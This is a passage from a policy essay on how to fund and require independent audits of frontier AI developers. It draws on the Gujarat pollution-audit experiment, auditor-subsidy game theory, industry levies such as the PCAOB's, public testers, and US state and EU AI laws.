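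This threat works only if the government notices the leniency. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2024 workshop with 33 experts acknowledges that governments still need clearer goals and stronger technical expertise, and it recommends pilots. Scholl also criticises the version that Fathom promotes, in which certification is voluntary. That version leaves out Hadfield and Clark's idea that a private regulator could impose serious penalties without losing the client's fees.

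The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a model would have to pay claims from its own capital, so it would want an accurate audit even if the developer wanted a flattering one. An Institute for Law & AI post, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, argues that insurers reduce risk out of self-interest. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

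But insurers need information before they can do this. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify customers' security. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune adds that there is no independent way to tell frontier AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. Compulsory insurance would create a buyer with a better motive, but somebody would first have to pay for the audit tools.

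### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors become more honest when someone other than the company they audit pays them comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

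The system already had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

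The study covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing their visits.
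- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. The results show how badly that system had worked:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
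|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75% to 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors invented readings just low enough to pass. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and also reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better incentives had changed how the same firms behaved.

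About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

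The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they couldn't isolate the effect of central payment. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. However, all auditors in the new system moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so that comparison was not randomised. The experiment shows what a neutral payer can achieve, but the central pool was money raised for the study, so the results don't show who would keep paying afterwards.

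### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But in Gujarat, certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did little while plants hired their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the audits. This makes it doubtful that a licence alone would keep an IVO honest, or that rotating embedded evaluators would be enough.

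Random assignment is much harder to copy in AI oversight because only a few organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year. A developer would soon meet the same evaluators again, and either side could influence the other through future access or job offers.

Random re-checks also deter less when an auditor does few audits. If each audit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a re-check, a Gujarat audit team with the maximum of 15 plants a year has about a 96 per cent chance of being re-checked at least once. An AI evaluator with three audits a year would have a 49 per cent chance. The payer could make up for this by re-checking every audit. At the earlier illustrative cost of $50,000 per use, re-checking 20 double-blind tests would cost $1 million.

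Privacy tools could make such re-checks easier. Pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second evaluator could repeat the test on it in an enclave without seeing the weights. Deciding what to measure is harder. Gujarat had legal limits and standard instruments for each pollutant, while two competent AI auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

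Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. About 10 per cent of the plants that submitted audits had had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. An honest AI audit may change much less if no customer or regulator responds to a bad result.

### When subsidies reward poor auditors

A government could subsidise auditors, but it may not know which are good. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to study this problem. Its main model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must have an auditor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a poor auditor never does. Good auditing costs more, so without a subsidy a good auditor earns −1 and a poor auditor earns 0, in arbitrary units.

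Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave. They can choose to be safe always, never, or only when the auditor is good. Over time, companies and auditors tend to copy their more successful peers.

The table shows what an auditor earns per company with a subsidy of 1.2, when companies are safe only under a good auditor:

| Payment | Good auditor | Poor auditor | Who earns more |
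|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | −1 | 0 | Poor auditor |
| Flat subsidy for everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 | Poor auditor |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 | Poor auditor |
| Subsidy withdrawn if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 | Good auditor |

A flat subsidy leaves the gap between the auditors unchanged. The bounty fails because companies behave safely under a good auditor, who then has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing in good methods, and companies become unsafe again.

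Bova et al. therefore recommend a "vigilant incentive", which pays every auditor and takes the money back from those who miss something they should have caught. In the main model, the subsidy only has to exceed the extra cost of auditing each company well. Mixing in bounties is risky, since making them a fifth of the subsidy was enough to destabilise the system. Accuracy pay in Gujarat was similar to a vigilant incentive in that auditors lost money when re-checks contradicted their reports.

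The payer must be able to find out what an auditor missed. Bova et al. expect governments to do this by monitoring AI incidents. A confidential audit makes this harder if it deletes all the evidence. Sealed records that somebody could open after an accident would help, but they would require storing sensitive data for longer.

In the model, subsidies had a weaker effect in a concentrated industry of about 10 AI companies, and Bova et al. warn that auditing might no longer be enough to protect society in that case. If companies stay unsafe whatever the auditor does, a good auditor loses money even with the vigilant subsidy of 1.2. The model leaves out bribery and collusion, and Bova et al. did not test it against data from real auditors, so it is more useful for identifying badly designed subsidies than for deciding how large a subsidy should be.

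### Industry pools and levies

An industry pool could provide the kind of central payment used in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would pay about $10 million to $50 million. In the earlier example, a double-blind system cost $6 million to set up and $50,000 per use, so one $10 million contribution would pay for the system and 80 uses.

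The fund would select and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. It would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. Audited companies would no longer pay their assessors directly, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may have other ties, such as shares in a developer or hopes of a job there.

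A voluntary pool is fragile because a member that dislikes a report can leave. If six developers contributed equally, one departure would remove a sixth of the income, and the threat of that loss could make the fund's managers cautious. Developers could also free ride by never joining.

A compulsory levy avoids both problems. Trout (2024) proposes one as part of an "AI Disaster Insurance Program". Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and adjusted for the efficiency of their methods. The money would have several uses, including risk modelling and safety research. Income from the fee could vary a lot from year to year because a few developers carry out the largest training runs.

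The United States already uses a levy to pay for the supervision of financial auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million (PCAOB, 2025). Public companies and broker-dealers must pay an "accounting support fee". According to Thomson Reuters, the fee will raise $306 million in 2026, about 85 per cent of the budget. Public companies will pay $280.3 million of this and broker-dealers the rest.

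No single company can threaten the PCAOB's funding by refusing to contribute, but the government can threaten it, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has to approve the budget and the fee. The fee fell by more than 18 per cent from 2025, and the PCAOB planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026. Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. A levy therefore protects a supervisor better against the companies it oversees than against politicians who want less supervision.

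The levy also leaves the basic conflict of interest in place, because American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. An AI levy could fund similar supervision while developers bought their own audits, or it could fund both. The Gujarat results favour funding both, at least for the audits that matter most to the public.

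### Donors and groups of users

Philanthropists have paid for much of the confidential audit technology so far. They can support research that may fail, and they do not need to earn the money back. But Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a large system of audits. A donor may change its priorities when a grant ends, and an evaluator with only one or two possible funders has to take their interests seriously.

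Donations also leave the developer in control of access, so METR still had to worry about being invited back, even though it took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation. Access includes conversations with staff. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, audits will be less informative, regardless of who pays for them.

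Sponsorship can sustain shared infrastructure for many years. Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in 2015, gives website owners free certificates that browsers need to set up secure connections. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, runs it with money from sponsors and donors. Its sponsors have included Mozilla, Cisco and Google, which benefit from a more secure web.

This could be a good model for open audit software such as PySyft, which also costs little to provide to each additional user. It is less suitable for the audits themselves. Let's Encrypt's software automatically checks that an applicant controls a web address, so a sponsor has almost no way to influence the result. An AI audit needs expert judgement and many hours of work, so sponsors would pay more and have more opportunity to influence the result.

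Users could also commission audits jointly. In the earlier example, 200 business customers would each spend $30,000 examining the same model. If they shared a $1 million audit instead, each would pay $5,000. The auditor would then answer to organisations that would suffer if it missed a fault.

Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name now used by several large German testing companies. Boiler owners had a strong reason to pay for inspections because an exploding boiler usually damages its owner's property. However, a group of banks has much less reason to pay for a test of whether criminals could use an AI model to attack a hospital.

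### Public money and public testers

Governments have the clearest reason to pay for tests of harm to people outside the market. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should carry out some of these tests themselves. It compares nine auditing systems in high-risk fields, mostly in the United States, and finds that public bodies tended to be more involved where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm.

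In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

Advanced AI scores highly on all four conditions, but some parts of an audit are more sensitive than others. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle black-box tests and reviews of a company's governance and security, under public oversight. A public tester would not have to win the developer's next contract, and fewer private firms would see the most valuable secrets.

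This division could reduce the need for privacy tools within one country. A developer might let security-cleared officials examine a model directly, as companies already do in other sensitive industries. The tools would still be useful if the developer did not trust the officials or a foreign government also wanted proof.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. They call their staffing figures rough. The PCAOB's 2026 budget allows roughly $330,000 in personnel costs per employee. At that rate, 300 staff would cost about $100 million a year, before computing and other expenses. The case studies by Stein and colleagues show who currently conducts audits but don't measure how well the audits work.

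In Bova et al.'s model, a government that regulates AI companies directly deters more unsafe behaviour than subsidised private auditors do, if both are equally good at detecting it. But it also slows companies down in cases where the risk is low and society would prefer faster progress. Private auditors do this less often because they stop investing where their work has little effect. The auditors' advantage shrinks if AI accidents would do a lot of harm to outsiders, because excessive caution is then a smaller mistake.

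Public testers can also lose political support. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that the Trump administration reorganised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that industry sources told the *New York Times* the centre had been "sidelined". The centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it cannot require them to give it access. A government that wants its country's companies to lead the world in AI may also prefer not to publish bad news about them.

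To spread these risks, Stein and colleagues suggest funding both public institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees. A fee set in law for several years would protect testers from sudden budget cuts better than one that officials could reduce every year, as the SEC reduced the PCAOB's.

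## Do legal requirements create enough demand?

A law can make developers pay for audits that neither customers nor donors would fund. Whether it also creates demand for confidential monitoring depends on what the law accepts as an audit. Illinois's law, for example, requires a yearly audit, but a developer could comply by letting a few people read documents in a guarded room.

### How a requirement changes the sums

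In the earlier example, a $10 million audit system was worth $23 million to everyone combined but only $7 million to the six developers, so they would not build it. A law requiring all six to take part would leave them $3 million worse off as a group and everyone else $16 million better off. In the version where the six gained $14 million, their gain exceeded the cost, but each had a reason to let the others pay. A law removes that option for the companies it covers. Customers, insurers and the public still pay nothing directly, though developers may recover some of the cost through their prices.

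A legal requirement also makes demand easier to predict, because a supplier can count the required audits. For frontier AI, that number may be small. Suppose six developers each need one audit a year, and all use the illustrative system that costs $6 million to set up and $50,000 per use. Over five years they would use it 30 times, at an average cost of $250,000 per use. If the law instead required a test of every new version, and each developer released ten versions a year, they would use it 300 times at an average of $70,000, plus the cost of adapting the system to each version. With so few developers, the frequency of audits may matter more than the number of companies covered.

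A legal requirement can lead developers to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies it. Suppose a review of documents costs $300,000 and a deeper, confidential audit costs $2 million. The deeper audit is worth an extra $1 million to the developer and an extra $5 million to other people. If both satisfy the law, the developer will choose the review, because the deeper audit would cost it another $1.7 million for only $1 million in added value. Society would lose a net benefit of $4.3 million. A law that doesn't specify how deep an audit must go may therefore create plenty of work for auditors without creating a market for privacy tools.

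### Current laws and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois had the only American AI law that required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's two auditing laws, signed that September, do not require any company to have an audit.

| Measure | Requires an audit? | Auditor's access | Protection of secrets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | All reasonably necessary materials | On-site review, limits on copying, and redactions | The developer may pay the auditor |
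| California SB 813 | No | Not specified | Verifiers may redact their annual reports | The assessed company may pay market rates |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Not in the official digest | Not in the official digest | Auditors pay a registration fee |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Not in the official summary | Not in the official summary | Typically the company seeking certification |
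| New York RAISE Act | No | No audit access | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | Not routinely, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | Interfaces, source code and other technical means | Officials and experts must keep secrets | The Commission pays for its own evaluations |
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | No reported terms | No reported terms | No reported terms |

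The texts of SB 315 and SB 813 do not mention privacy-enhancing technologies, and neither do the official summaries of AB 1405 and the Connecticut pilot. The EU's wording on technical means is broad enough to include an enclave but does not require one.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's main section, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

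Auditors get strong access rights on paper, including to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can make them work on its premises and stop them from copying material or taking notes. The list of permitted precautions is open-ended, so a developer could ask an auditor to use an enclave, but it has little reason to pay for one if a reading room is enough.

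The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a developer that cared only about the penalty might save money by skipping the first one, unless a court counted the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the penalty would.

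California has started by regulating the auditors instead. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An audit performed to a standard identified under the law will be relevant, but not conclusive, in a later lawsuit over harm. This gives developers some reason to buy an audit, but a weaker one than a guaranteed legal defence would. An IVO can lose its status for lapses in cybersecurity, which should reassure developers who share secrets with it. From January 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of the controls companies need in order to comply with state AI law. Auditors will not be allowed to seek a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

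Connecticut's pilot is part of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The act lets the consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). The act also requires a separate evaluation of the pilot. Certification would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability, according to AI Frontiers. The pilot could provide evidence on whether companies will volunteer for audits in return for a modest legal benefit.

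New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Large developers must describe their own policy for using third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they are not required to have an audit.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.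 For a company with sales of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois penalty for one violation. But the Commission decides when to use this power, so a supplier can't predict how many evaluations there will be.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026), so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence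 Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026), but the appointment doesn't make the accord binding.

A federal law could go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. An earlier discussion draft required verification twice a year and gave verifiers access to staff as well as records, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That would have meant twice as many audits as Illinois requires, but still very few for a tool with a high setup cost.

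### Paying for the shared tools

A legal requirement to have an audit doesn't fund the software, test questions and training that auditors need. Illinois charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and California will use auditors' registration fees to run their registry. Neither charge is meant to finance privacy technology.

SB 813 does support standards, which many auditors can reuse. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The draft the Assembly committee examined in July also allowed voluntary pilots, but the final law doesn't mention them. Pilots could have tested whether auditors find more with an enclave than in a reading room.

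In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to pay for some of this. In a policy framework that the committee quotes, it asked governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators can remain financially independent of any developer. It also called for funding to help new evaluators get started.

Illinois's fee shows how a state could collect the money. If a legislature extended such a fee to cover the illustrative $6 million setup cost, six developers sharing it equally would pay $1 million each. Each double-blind test would then cost only $50,000, and a developer choosing between audits would have much less reason to prefer the cheap review. Paying for the tool and requiring audits can therefore each make the other more effective.

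### Government purchasing

A government can also create demand by refusing to buy models that lack a suitable audit. This falls between a voluntary market and a general law, because only developers that want the government's business have to comply. Officials can specify a deeper audit in a contract and revise the terms at the next purchase, which is usually easier than amending a statute. Promising to buy for several years also gives suppliers more confidence to invest.

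Under FedRAMP, a US federal programme for cloud security that began in 2011, a cloud company typically hires an accredited outside assessor to examine its service, and federal agencies can reuse the results. A similar programme for AI could accept a double-blind test in the same way, with the government paying for the shared system and developers paying for each use.

The condition's influence depends on how much the contract is worth to the developer. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer will accept it to earn $30 million in profit but not to earn $1 million. A small country may therefore have little influence unless it buys jointly with others. Agencies may also waive the condition when they urgently want a particular model.

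Even a valuable government contract may cover only part of what a developer does. The developer could offer the government a separate, more cautious version of its model and leave the version everyone else uses unaudited. It could also run a more powerful model internally without selling it. Purchasing rules are probably most useful for getting an oversight tool its first few dozen uses, and much less useful for overseeing a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny.

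### Certificate Transparency

Private companies can sometimes impose a requirement as effectively as a state. Secure websites confirm their identity to browsers with certificates, which are issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other websites, which somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. Website owners had no reliable way to find out that another authority had issued a certificate in their name.

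Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Operators can add entries to these logs but can't quietly remove them. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to include it. The browser checks for that promise before trusting the certificate. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

Google's Chrome browser began requiring public logging of all new public certificates at the end of April 2018, and Apple followed in October. No general law obliged certificate authorities to take part, but few websites would pay for a certificate that triggered a security warning for most of their visitors. Google had already acted against one large authority, Symantec. After finding that Symantec had issued unauthorised certificates, Google made it log all new ones from June 2016, and Chrome later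 stopped trusting its certificates.

Browser makers had this power because they controlled the route to the user and didn't depend on certificate authorities for income. Websites could also switch authorities quite easily, so losing one supplier did little harm. The check was also automatic and cost almost nothing per connection. Google, Cloudflare and several certificate authorities ran the logs, so the companies involved paid for most of the shared infrastructure themselves.

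Cloud providers have some of the same power over AI developers. They rent out the computers that many developers need to train models and serve customers, so a condition in their contracts could apply even to models that nobody sells. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and have invested in other developers, and they would risk losing very large customers if they imposed a strict condition. OpenAI and Anthropic each use several providers and could move work to a more lenient one. If the providers agreed on a common condition, they would have to consider antitrust law.

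Large customers have less leverage if they need a particular model. The bank in the earlier example could demand an audit, but it would have few alternatives if the developer refused. A company that controls a device or a popular application has more leverage because it can decide which model millions of people use. Apple's devices, for example, send requests to Private Cloud Compute only if the server can prove that it is running software listed in a public log. That check protects users' data and shows which software is running, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe.

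A similar log for AI could record a fingerprint of each model version and whether it had a valid audit, without revealing the model or the full report. A cloud provider or a customer's software could check the entry automatically. Since the audit would still need expert judgement, the precedent is stronger for narrow claims, such as which version is running, than for general claims about safety.

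### Objections and replies

Companies that operate in several places may have to pay for more than one audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Lawmakers can limit this duplication. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law that its emergency management agency has designated as equivalent, and California's agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements. The $500 million revenue threshold also protects small companies. A $2 million audit would cost a company at the threshold 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

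However, the revenue threshold may exempt a developer with a very powerful model but few customers, which is also the kind of company that market pressure is least likely to reach. A threshold based only on computing power would cover such a developer, but could impose heavy costs on a young company.

Critics also worry that audits will become a box-ticking exercise. This concern is reasonable in Illinois, where the developer writes much of the framework it is audited against. The law does require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls and a description of the audit's methods, which will give readers some basis for telling a serious audit from a superficial one. A stronger law could list questions that every audit must answer, such as whether the tested model is the one customers use. Developers and auditors could then choose any method that answered those questions convincingly,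 so the law wouldn't require a technology that might soon be outdated.

There may be too few competent auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They have an interest in resisting regulation, but the law firm Latham & Watkins also expects the Illinois rules to significantly limit the choice of auditors at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from developers.

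The usual reply is that auditors won't train or hire people until they expect work, and a legal deadline gives them a reason to start. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing the law and the first audits, which begin in January 2028. But California has until that same month to decide what makes an IVO competent, and its registry doesn't have to open until a year later. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to work without California's standards. Starting with narrow audits in the first year and requiring deeper ones later would reduce the risk that developers buy poor audits because no others are available.

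Legal requirements are harder to enforce against developers abroad. A state can restrict companies that do business within its borders, but it may struggle to collect a penalty from one with no office or assets there. It can do even less about a model whose weights anyone can download. Strict rules in one place could also lead a developer to train its models elsewhere.

A government that controls access to a large market has some influence over foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and a developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it. Privacy tools have a clear advantage here because a foreign developer may accept a double-blind test even if it won't let another country's inspectors into its offices. Governments would still have to agree on whose hardware to trust, and a developer that didn't want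 to sell in the regulated market could refuse the test.
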